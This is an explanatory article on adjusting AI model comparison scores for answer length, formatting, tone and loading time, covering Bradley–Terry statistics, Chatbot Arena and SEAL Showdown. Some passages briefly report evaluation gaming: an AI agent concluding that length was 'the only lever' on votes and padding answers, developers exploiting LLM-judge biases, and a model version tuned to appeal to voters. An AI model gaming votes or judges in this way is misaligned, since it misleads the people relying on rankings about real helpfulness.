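# Adjusting for length, formatting and tone when AI answers are compared

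## How comparisons become scores, and what adjusting for presentation means

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly write open-ended text, most of which has no answer key. Researchers therefore compare models in pairs. Two models answer the same request, a judge picks the better answer, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these picks into one score per model. Developers cite the resulting rankings and train new models on the same kind of data.

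Judges respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), conference visitors and people online compared chatbots, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. Length is one *presentation feature*, a measurable property of how a model writes an answer. Others are the number of bold spans, headers or list items, the use of emoji, and the tone. People who run comparisons now try to subtract the influence of these features from the scores. The arithmetic is easy, but interpreting the adjusted score is much harder, because an answer may be longer for a good reason.

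### Where answers compete

An arena is a website, open to anyone, where human votes decide the outcome of each comparison. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Voters can still see the length and formatting of each answer. The research group LMSYS started the site in 2023, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. A company called Arena now runs it. Arena's rules as of April 2026, published as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it enters the ranking.

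An LLM judge is a language model that takes the visitor's place. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to correct AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction, and a version of GPT-4 gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of those probabilities is the tested model's win rate. The benchmark is cheap enough to run every week during development. AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because people had shown similar preferences. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Other benchmarks use the arenas' statistical methods. Arena-Hard-v2, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026)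 uses, applies the regression described below to an LLM judge's verdicts, with length as an optional extra term.

A reward model scores one answer at a time. Developers train it on pairs in which someone has marked the better answer, then use its scores to train or select other models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. This process produces no league table to correct. If the marked pairs favour long answers, the score will favour them too, and a model trained against that score learns to write at length.

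In a debate, two models (or two people) argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a side. Speech length matters here too, as do confidence and rhetorical polish. Arena votes can only be checked against other votes, but debate experimenters usually choose questions with a known right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it. This is a large advantage for studying presentation.

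### From wins to points

Arena operators turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength *s*, and the chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A has strength 16 and B has strength 9, A wins 16 times in 25, or 64% of the time. Statisticians prefer to work with the logarithm of strength, $\beta = \ln s$, because the formula then becomes a logistic regression:

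$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-odds of a win for A. Odds of 16 to 9 are 1.78, and the logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575. The number $\beta$ is the *model coefficient*. Software finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

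Only differences between coefficients affect the predictions, so the zero point is free. Operators use that freedom to make the numbers look like chess ratings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the usual conversion:

$$\text{Rating} = 1000 + \frac{400\,\beta}{\ln 10}$$

On this scale, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of votes, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. The rescaling is "purely cosmetic", as Arena says, but it makes small differences look large. A model 20 points ahead wins only 53 votes in 100.

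Until late 2023 the arena used Elo ratings, as chess does. The operator updates these after every game, so recent games count for more, which suits players who improve. Most language models don't change, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives this as the reason for moving to Bradley–Terry. If a model's strength is constant, the order of the games should not matter, and fitting all of them at once gives steadier ratings and better confidence intervals.

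Fitting a Bradley–Terry model loses much of the information in the comparisons. The 116 models in Zilinskas and colleagues' French data form 6,670 possible pairs, which Bradley–Terry reduces to 115 free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Fang and colleagues list this as Bradley–Terry's basic limitation. It also applies to reward models, and adjusting for presentation does not fix it.

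The adjustment itself is one more term in the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here *z* measures how much A's answer exceeds B's on some presentation feature in that battle, and $\gamma$ is the *style coefficient*, which shows how strongly a difference in that feature is associated with winning. Fitting $\gamma$ together with the $\beta$s is called *style control*. Arena's version has terms for length and three kinds of formatting. Fitting the model without style terms gives the raw ranking instead of the adjusted one.

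This extension came from sports statistics, long before chatbots. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) generalises a home-advantage model in which *z* records who plays at home, and the home side in an even match wins with probability $\sigma(\gamma)$. In Yan's simulated tournaments, the error in the estimated strengths grew quickly with the home advantage when the fitted model left that advantage out, but barely changed when the model included it.

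Adjusting for home advantage is plainly right, because the league's fixture list decides who plays at home, regardless of a team's skill. But a language model writes its own answers, and how much it writes is part of what it does. Most of the trouble with style control comes from that difference.

### What a longer answer can mean

A model that writes long answers may win comparisons because the judge favors longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the usual test for this, in which experimenters reword an answer at greater length without adding information and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The survey also notes a weakness of the test, that rewording may alter fluency and style along with length.

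Length may also be a sign of completeness. An answer may be long because it covers exceptions or shows its working, and the judge may be rewarding that content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate completeness from padding, using GPT-4 as both writer and judge. They took GPT-4's ordinary answers as the reference, which fixes the reference win rate at 50%. Pasting the same answer three times brought the win rate below 50%, as did a prompt for long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. A prompt for comprehensive coverage of the relevant points raised the win rate, and a prompt for brevity lowered it.

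That is decent evidence that this judge did not reward length alone, but weaker evidence that it rewarded usefulness. Pasting the same text three times is crude padding, and a smooth paragraph of restatement might well have done better. Hu and colleagues also measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is, which rises with unwanted detail as well as wanted detail. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that LLM judges have a known weakness for citations, figures and technical terms, which they favour whether or not these are correct.

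An odd result from human voters gives the completeness explanation some support. Huang and colleagues had AI agents train chatbots, collected people's votes on the chatbots, and let the agents train them further. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its rating, adjusted for length and formatting, rose from 207 points behind the reference model to 35 points behind. If the longer answers had gained only the usual advantage of length, the adjustment should have cancelled the gain. Perhaps many of the earlier answers were too short to be useful. But the agent also changed other things during those three days, so the result doesn't prove that longer answers caused the improvement.

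Whichever of the two stories is true, length has a third role as a *mediator*, something through which a cause acts. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, and the length may affect the vote. A *confounder*, by contrast, affects both the quantity of interest and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent link between them. If a company sends its hardest questions to its largest model, difficulty is a confounder, and the large model will look worse than it is.

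Writers on this subject often use "confounder" and "mediator" interchangeably. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, treat length as a confounder, but add that the definition is to some extent open to interpretation. Dubois and colleagues treat it mainly as a mediator, and they have the better case. An arena picks its two models before either answers, so the length of an answer cannot influence which models are compared. Both models also answer the same prompt, so neither gets a harder one. The raw comparison is therefore already close to a fair experiment on which model voters prefer, and controlling for length changes the question rather than making the experiment fairer.

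A confounder still affects both an answer's length and the vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation on a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. The regression includes a variable for length but none for the explanation, so the style coefficient includes some of the reasoning's effect on the vote.

### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

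Epidemiologists have separate names for the old question and the new one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* retells a standard example in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of directly causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. A woman deciding whether to take the pill wants to know the *total effect*, which is the change in clots when she starts taking it, including any change that comes from preventing pregnancy. A chemist who suspects the compound itself wants to know the *controlled direct effect*, which is the change when a woman starts taking the pill while pregnancy is held fixed at one value.

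In symbols, and following the definition in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, let $Y_{A,m}$ be the vote that model A would get if its answer had length *m*. The controlled direct effect at that length is

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y_{A,m}] - E[Y_{B,m}]$$

Style control aims to estimate this quantity, on the log-odds scale, with the two answers equally long. Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that their benchmark is meant to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

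Someone choosing a model will receive answers at the model's usual length, so they need to know the total effect on helpfulness. Votes record preference, which is only a proxy for helpfulness. When a model wins votes by padding its answers, the total effect on votes overstates the total effect on helpfulness, and part of its lead should be removed. The lead is real if longer answers win because they are more complete, and the user will get the full benefit. The controlled direct effect suits a narrower set of people, such as a developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved the content or only made answers longer. A user who always asks for 100 words would do better to compare the models with that instruction in place, because a regression on answers written without a length limit is a poor guide to how a model writes with one.

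*Overcorrection* means removing the part of a lead that comes from real quality along with the part that comes from presentation. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) define the more general problem, overadjustment bias, as what happens when adjusting for a variable increases bias. They stress that the term is meaningless until one has specified the quantity to be estimated. For example, controlling for a mediator is an error when estimating the total effect, but may be correct when estimating the controlled direct effect.

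They also argue that this error can enlarge a difference as well as shrink it. In their simulated example, better-educated women have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. Controlling for smoking, which is less common among the educated, increases the difference to 13 points. Similarly, if a model wins in an arena with short answers, controlling for length enlarges its lead. If those answers are short because they omit something users need, the adjusted ranking places the model higher because of the omission.

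Even someone who wants the controlled direct effect may not get it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two conditions under which the total effect splits neatly into a direct part and a part that runs through the mediator. Nothing unmeasured may influence both the mediator and the outcome, and the mediator must affect the outcome in the same way whatever the exposure. The step-by-step explanation violates the first condition. A model whose additional paragraphs are worth more than its rival's violates the second, and the direct effect then depends on the length at which the answers are held fixed.

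Breaking the first condition distorts the comparison in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose A usually writes more than B because A usually shows its reasoning. The battles in which their answers are equally long then include prompts on which A left its reasoning out, so a comparison at equal length sets A's less typical answers against B's normal ones.

### One lead, two readings

In the earlier example, model A wins 64% of its votes against model B. A's answers are also longer, by one unit of a length feature whose style coefficient is 0.3.

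| | Log-odds | A's share of votes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as the models write them | 0.575 | 64% | 100 |
| Part that goes with length (1 × 0.3) | 0.300 | | 52 |
| Length held equal | 0.275 | 57% | 48 |

A coefficient of 0.3 is realistic. Huang and colleagues estimated 0.17 for length in one round of voting and 0.39 in the next, and they quote 0.25 from Arena's published figures of 2024. This variation makes a large difference to A's adjusted lead, which is about 70 points with a coefficient of 0.17 and about 32 with 0.39.

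If the extra text is padding, 48 points is the fairer figure, because A's advantage in content would win it only 57% of votes and the rest of its lead came from the judge's preference for longer answers. If the extra text is reasoning that B left out, 100 is fairer, because the adjustment removes 52 points that A earned by including it. If the extra text is half padding and half reasoning, the fairer figure is 74.

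More votes will not settle which. Write *d* for the difference in length in any one battle, and imagine two worlds. In the first, A's content is better by 0.275, and the judge adds 0.3 for every unit of extra length regardless of what the text contains. In the second, the judge takes no notice of length at all. Length grows only when a model includes more worked reasoning, and each unit of that reasoning is truly worth 0.3. In both worlds A wins a battle with probability

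$$\sigma(0.275 + 0.3\,d)$$

Every vote is as likely in one world as in the other. Both worlds will therefore give the same coefficients, the same adjusted ranking and the same quality of fit, whether there are a thousand votes or a hundred million. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that when the only evidence comes from an LLM judge that favours long answers, more verdicts make the biased estimate more precise but never recover the true one. A change in the ranking does not show that the control worked either. As Baird and Bieber (2024) argue in *The Epistemology behind Covariate Adjustment*, adjustment removes whatever the variables share, regardless of why they share it, so the size of the change is not evidence that a confounder has been removed.

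Adjusting for presentation can change the conclusion drawn from a ranking. In the first round of the *RSI Arena* votes, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161. With length and formatting held equal, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. Both fell because each rating is relative to the average of all the models in the arena, and the adjustment brought both chatbots closer to that average. Whether AI agents matched NVIDIA's engineers or came second to them depends on whether one uses the adjusted or the raw scores, and the votes provide no basis for choosing between the two.

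A small part of any such shift comes from the use of log-odds. Smit and colleagues caution that adding a variable to a regression on log-odds can move the other coefficients even when that variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator. If A's answers are one unit longer than B's in half the battles and one unit shorter in the other half, length favours neither side overall. Yet if A's true lead at equal length is 100 points, its lead in the raw ranking will be about 98. With style coefficients of this size, the artefact is a couple of points and can be ignored, but it grows as the coefficients do.

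Outside information breaks the tie. In debates, it can come from the known right answers. Elsewhere, researchers have to set the length of answers deliberately instead of just recording it, and Li and colleagues named randomised trials of this kind as their next step. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows the value and limits of this approach. After retraining for style, a model made certain disclosures about 22 percentage points less often than before, and answer length was the suspected cause. Controlling for the observed length would have over-adjusted, because the retraining had changed the length, so the researchers instead instructed the models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap. They conclude only that length is *sufficient* to produce such a gap, not that retraining produced the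 original gap by changing length.

### Where the style coefficient comes from

The figure of 0.3 cannot come from A's habit of writing more than B. If A always wrote 600 tokens and B always wrote 300, one could attribute any share of A's lead to length, lower A's model coefficient to compensate, and predict every vote equally well. Yan proves that, in general, the data do not determine the style coefficient at all when each competitor's feature stays constant across comparisons.

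The regression estimates the length coefficient from variation between battles. A may write far more than B on some prompts and only slightly more on others, and the regression measures whether A wins more often when the gap is larger. It pools this pattern across all pairs in the arena into a single coefficient, then adjusts each model's score by that coefficient times how much more or less than other models it usually writes. Results from Zilinskas and colleagues suggest how much models' habits could otherwise affect the estimate. In their French votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which model had written the answer, and 11% higher odds when it included the models' identities.

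Going from "A wins more often when it writes more than usual" to "A wins this much because it usually writes more than B" is an extrapolation. It assumes that a given amount of extra length has the same effect for every model and prompt, which the French data directly contradict. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning, or roughly 64 points; among longer answers, it went with 6% higher odds, or roughly 11 points. A single coefficient falls between these values, so it subtracts too much from the score of a model whose answers are all long already and too little from that of a model that gains by stretching two sentences into five.

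Presentation features also tend to occur together. Long answers contain more lists, and answers with lists tend to have headers and bold text. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted each formatting feature alone, headers were associated with 22% higher odds of winning and lists with 17%. With five formatting features in the same regression, the figures fell to 9% and 7%. Neither set of figures gives the true contribution of a header, because the first includes the effects of the features that accompany it, and the second divides the shared effect based on the few battles in which one feature appeared without the others.

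That division is unstable. Between Huang and colleagues' two rounds, a few days apart, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero, while the one for length more than doubled. This doesn't show that voters' tastes changed, because the chatbots were different and the margins of error are wide, with 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. Model ratings are more stable than the separate coefficients, provided the regression includes all the overlapping features, because their combined contribution can be estimated more precisely than each one alone. If length is the only control, its coefficient absorbs some of the effect of lists and bold text, so the "length" adjustment lowers a model's rating partly because of its formatting.

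## Adding length and markdown to arena rankings

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. People who used both tended to think Claude deserved a higher rank. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that voters were rewarding length and formatting, so they added both to the arena's regression. The original version of their LMSYS post, *Does style matter?*, gives the method and full results.

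They chose four features: the answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold spans and list items. Models produce the last three in markdown, a plain-text notation that the website displays as formatting. The extended regression is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{lists}})$$

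Any other feature that can be counted or scored, including tone, could be added in the same way. Li and colleagues mention words typical of refusals and features that a language model identifies by itself.

### Measuring a difference in style

For each feature, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Their example is a gap of 20 tokens. Dividing it by the combined length of the two answers gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The gap counts about 17 times as much between the shorter answers, which seems right, since a reader would hardly notice it between the longer ones. AlpacaEval's regression scales length differently. The last step is to rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the battles.

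This measure depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33, whether it has 40 tokens or 4,000, and no answer can get more than 1.

The same formula behaves oddly for formatting, where counts are often zero. If B's answer has no bold text, A gets the maximum of 1 whether it has one bold phrase or thirty. If B has one bold phrase and A has three, A gets only 0.5. So the adjustment captures whether an answer has any formatting much better than it captures excess formatting, which is what people usually complain about.

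### Which models moved

With all four features in the regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, or about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, each equivalent to about 5 points or less. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the effects of formatting were secondary.

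The coefficients support that, but the changes in rank don't. LMSYS also ran the regression with length alone and with formatting alone, and reported how the ranks of 20 models changed. Formatting alone moved 11 models further than length alone did, length alone moved one further, and the other eight moved equally far. Several models can share a rank, because a model drops a place only when another is clearly ahead of it.

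| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A small formatting coefficient can still matter if models differ consistently in how they format. The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out. The coefficient for lists is then 0.111, and the three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211, compared with 0.074 when length is included. The length coefficient barely changes, from 0.267 without formatting to 0.249 with it. Most of the apparent effect of formatting on its own therefore overlaps with the effect of length. This probably explains why Claude 3 Opus rises eight places with a control for formatting alone, but six with controls for both.

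An unchanged ranking can be misleading. Controlling for length alone raised the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro two places, and controlling for formatting alone lowered it three. With both controls, it had the same rank as with neither.

The top of the overall ranking hardly changed, with ChatGPT's latest version still first and two experimental Gemini models still second. On the arena's ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The post describes Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, as rising substantially, but its tables show the model staying sixth overall and moving from fourth to third on hard prompts.

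Li and colleagues hoped the adjusted coefficients would better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", but acknowledged that they had observed votes rather than run an experiment. They named chain of thought, or step-by-step working, as an unobserved confounder. If voters reward it, the length coefficient will be too high, and the adjustment will penalize models that show their working.

This error should be largest on hard prompts, where showing the working matters most. GPT-4o-mini did fall further on those prompts, by seven places compared with five overall. But the same thing would happen if length and lists had been masking a small model's weak answers to hard questions, and the votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The only outside support in the post for the adjusted ranking is that it agrees better with people's impressions of Claude. This is weak evidence, because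 those impressions prompted the adjustment.

### From an option to the default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard and, according to Huang and colleagues, has been the default since May 2025. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena, as the company was then called, is consistent with that date. In August 2025, LMArena announced an exception: the leaderboard for models with web search would return to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default, because style had different effects there. Answers built on search results include citations and quoted material, so it isn't surprising that coefficients from ordinary chat would not apply to them.

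The coefficients seem steadier within ordinary chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes them as fairly stable over time.

In 2026, the arena still uses a Bradley–Terry regression with style terms. Arena chose the model partly because such terms are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*. Huang and colleagues copied the arena's method in October 2026, using the same four features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

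Since July 2025 the arena has also given less weight to battles between models that appear often, to treat new models with few votes fairly. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. The arena now gives each model a unique rank and a *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The spread helps readers interpret a style adjustment, because a move of three places within a spread of six may not reflect a real change.

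In May 2026 the arena added two more terms to its regression, one for each of two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns.

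These two corrections are much easier to defend than style control because they adjust for circumstances that the site creates. A model doesn't choose its side of the screen or who wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Continuing from text by another model from the same company may lead to better answers, since LMArena had found that Gemini models did better in long conversations when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Crediting a model with this advantage would still be unfair, because its rivals might do as well if they could also continue from their own company's text.

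### Showdown, and the price of a slow answer

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for a feature that the arena does not. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a chat application in which registered users can talk to many models. The application occasionally offers a comparison. If the user accepts, the current model and a hidden second model answer the next message side by side.

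Length had a large effect. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures add up to 87%, and ties probably account for most of the rest. Some of the difference will be due to the models, because those that write longer answers may also be better.

Scale AI's regression uses the raw difference in tokens, without dividing it by the two answers' total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones, and the few battles with enormous gaps have a lot of influence. The French votes support the arena's relative measure, because extra length mattered far more among short answers. For formatting, the raw count has an advantage because it distinguishes one bold phrase from thirty.

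Controlling for length alone lowered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models write unusually long answers. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale obtained o3's answers through an interface that often returned them without markdown, and left them unchanged. The adjusted rank is therefore the better guide for using o3 in an application that formats its output, while the unadjusted rank is better if users will see the same raw text.

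The new control is for loading time. Both answers appear as the models produce them, so the user can see which is slower. Slower answers won more often when the other features were held equal. Scale suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, as they might with a person, but says an unobserved confounder could also explain the pattern.

Some of the models were "thinking" variants, which write out reasoning before they answer. This takes time and may also improve the answer. Scale tested three Claude models both with and without thinking, and controlling for loading time alone lowered all three thinking variants. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh with thinking and from second to fourth without it. With all the controls together, each thinking variant finished behind the same model without thinking, by 26 points for the two Opus models and 42 for Sonnet 4.

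Whether controlling for loading time removes a bias depends on why slower answers win. If users merely associate waiting with quality, the thinking variants received votes that their answers did not deserve, and the control correctly removes them. If thinking takes longer because it produces better answers, the control penalizes the thinking variants for the time they spent improving them.

In Scale's direct comparisons between the twins, the thinking variants did better on difficult prompts, but thinking made little difference on easier ones. A general preference for slow answers should have helped them on easy prompts too. This suggests that at least part of the loading-time effect comes from better answers, and that controlling for loading time therefore overcorrects. The evidence isn't conclusive, since models may think for less time on easy prompts, which would give a preference for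 slow answers less effect there.

Scale could settle this with a simple experiment: hold back a random selection of finished answers for a few seconds before showing them. If the delayed answers won no more often than the others, voters would not value the wait itself, and the loading-time term should be removed.

Even if the delay did win votes, the adjusted rank would be hard to use. It estimates how a thinking variant would do if it answered as fast as its rival, but a Claude that answers that fast is usually the one that doesn't think. Scale's broader finding, that thinking adds little in everyday chat, is better supported than the ranks because it rests on the direct contests as well as the regression. That finding is about Scale's users, though, and only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding and 4% about reasoning.

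### Borrowing someone else's coefficients

Huang and colleagues estimated their own style coefficients in each of their two rounds of voting, and printed them beside the values that Chatbot Arena published in 2024. The operators of a new arena with few votes might otherwise take the coefficients from a large one.

| Votes (95% interval in brackets) | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
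| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Given the width of the intervals, a jump this large in the length coefficient would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The arena's length coefficient of 0.249 also lies inside both intervals. The arena differs more clearly from the two rounds on lists, where its coefficient of 0.031 lies below both intervals and the two rounds' estimates are fairly similar.

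Comparing the row totals is more informative than comparing single coefficients. If one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on all four features, the first round's coefficients give it an advantage of 0.679 in log-odds, or 118 points, and the second round's give it 0.726, or 126 points. The total effect of presentation is therefore nearly the same in both rounds, although it is divided very differently among the features. The arena's coefficients give 0.323, or 56 points, so using them instead would have removed less than half as much.

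The coefficients could differ even if the voters had the same tastes, because each one measures the effect of one standard deviation, and the size of a standard deviation depends on which models are in the arena. If voters in every arena add 0.75 to the log-odds for each unit of relative length, the coefficient will be 0.25 in an arena where relative length has a standard deviation of 0.33, and 0.375 in one where answers vary more and the standard deviation is 0.5. Huang and colleagues' first round included one chatbot with a median answer of 61 tokens and others with medians above 500, so its answer lengths probably varied more than those of the polished commercial models on Chatbot Arena. A coefficient can be interpreted only alongside the standard deviation used to compute it.

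Tastes and circumstances may also differ. Many of Huang and colleagues' voters were researchers at a conference, and their chatbots were small models, some of which often answered in a sentence or two. A list from such a model may be a sign that it answered the question at all. After the first round, one of the AI agents that trained the chatbots concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. Training on votes in this way can change what length is associated with, so a coefficient estimated beforehand may be out of date.

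The choice of coefficients could have changed the second round's result. In the raw ranking, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the one trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 93 points, 1,134 to 1,041. In extra direct contests, some with web search, voters chose NVIDIA's chatbot 39 times and the Astra-trained one 18 times, with 8 votes for neither. But adjusting for style shifted the gap by 100 points and put the Astra-trained chatbot 7 points ahead, effectively a tie given the margins of error.

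If all of that shift came from length, the arena's coefficient would have removed about 63 points and left NVIDIA's chatbot 30 points ahead. The remaining lead would have been bigger if some of the shift came from lists, because the arena's coefficient for lists is only a seventh as large. Huang and colleagues were right to use their own votes, but with 1,096 votes the length coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.56. If all of the shift came from length, a coefficient of 0.24 would leave NVIDIA's chatbot about 30 points ahead, and 0.56 would put it nearly 50 points behind.

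## Adjusting for tone, and the error left by imperfect measures

A program can count tokens and bold spans exactly, but friendliness is harder to measure, so adjusting for tone relies on judgement, usually a language model's. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), the arena's researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji in each answer and a label for its tone to the style regression. They called the result *sentiment control*.

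Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and labeled the chatbot's tone using one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" included anger and sarcasm. Its instructions were to judge only the chatbot's tone, ignoring the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself.

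### How much tone mattered

When the regression controlled for length, markdown, emoji and tone, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

The arena's operator said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta had customized the experimental version of Maverick to appeal to voters and had not made this clear enough. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared that version's answers with those of the Maverick that Meta released to the public, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which answer showed more of each trait. The arena version was more enthusiastic in at least 97% of the pairs where Gemini found a difference. Its answers were also almost always longer and used more bold and italics. Because these traits differed together, the comparison is a poor guide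 to the effect of tone alone.

Length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to its value in 2024. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Emoji made practically no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004.

Tone appears to have a much larger effect in raw win rates. Each figure below is the percentage of battles the tone on the left won against the tone at the top.

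| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 98 points. The tone coefficients account for much less. They add up to 28 points if one unit of each tone feature is one standard deviation, as with the earlier style features, and if going from neutral to very positive is a change of three standard deviations on both, which is generous unless a tone is rare. Most of the remaining lead probably comes from other differences between positive and neutral answers. Positive answers may be longer, and they may come more often from recent models, which Chen and colleagues had noticed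 were more expressive than older ones.

They also fitted the regression with only emoji and tone, leaving out length and markdown. The coefficients rose to 0.042 for very positive tone and 0.026 for positive tone, and fell to −0.046 for neutral tone. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that positive tone has a strong effect even without formatting. But these three coefficients are between a third and almost a half smaller in magnitude in the full regression, so part of the apparent effect of tone overlaps with other features, as it did for formatting earlier.

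The post promised that sentiment control would soon cover every leaderboard category, but the version of the arena's method that Huang and colleagues used in 2026 had no terms for tone or emoji.

### When the user asked for the tone

The oddest result is in the table's first row, where very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot that joins in and mark down one that deflects. An answer to such a request has to be sarcastic rather than kind to do the task, but the label can't reflect this because the labeller had to ignore the request.

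The 54% may rest on few votes. The post gives no vote counts, but its figure for very negative against positive answers, 0.402597, is exactly what 31 wins in 77 battles would give. If very negative answers were compared with neutral ones only a few hundred times, the 54% could be due to chance.

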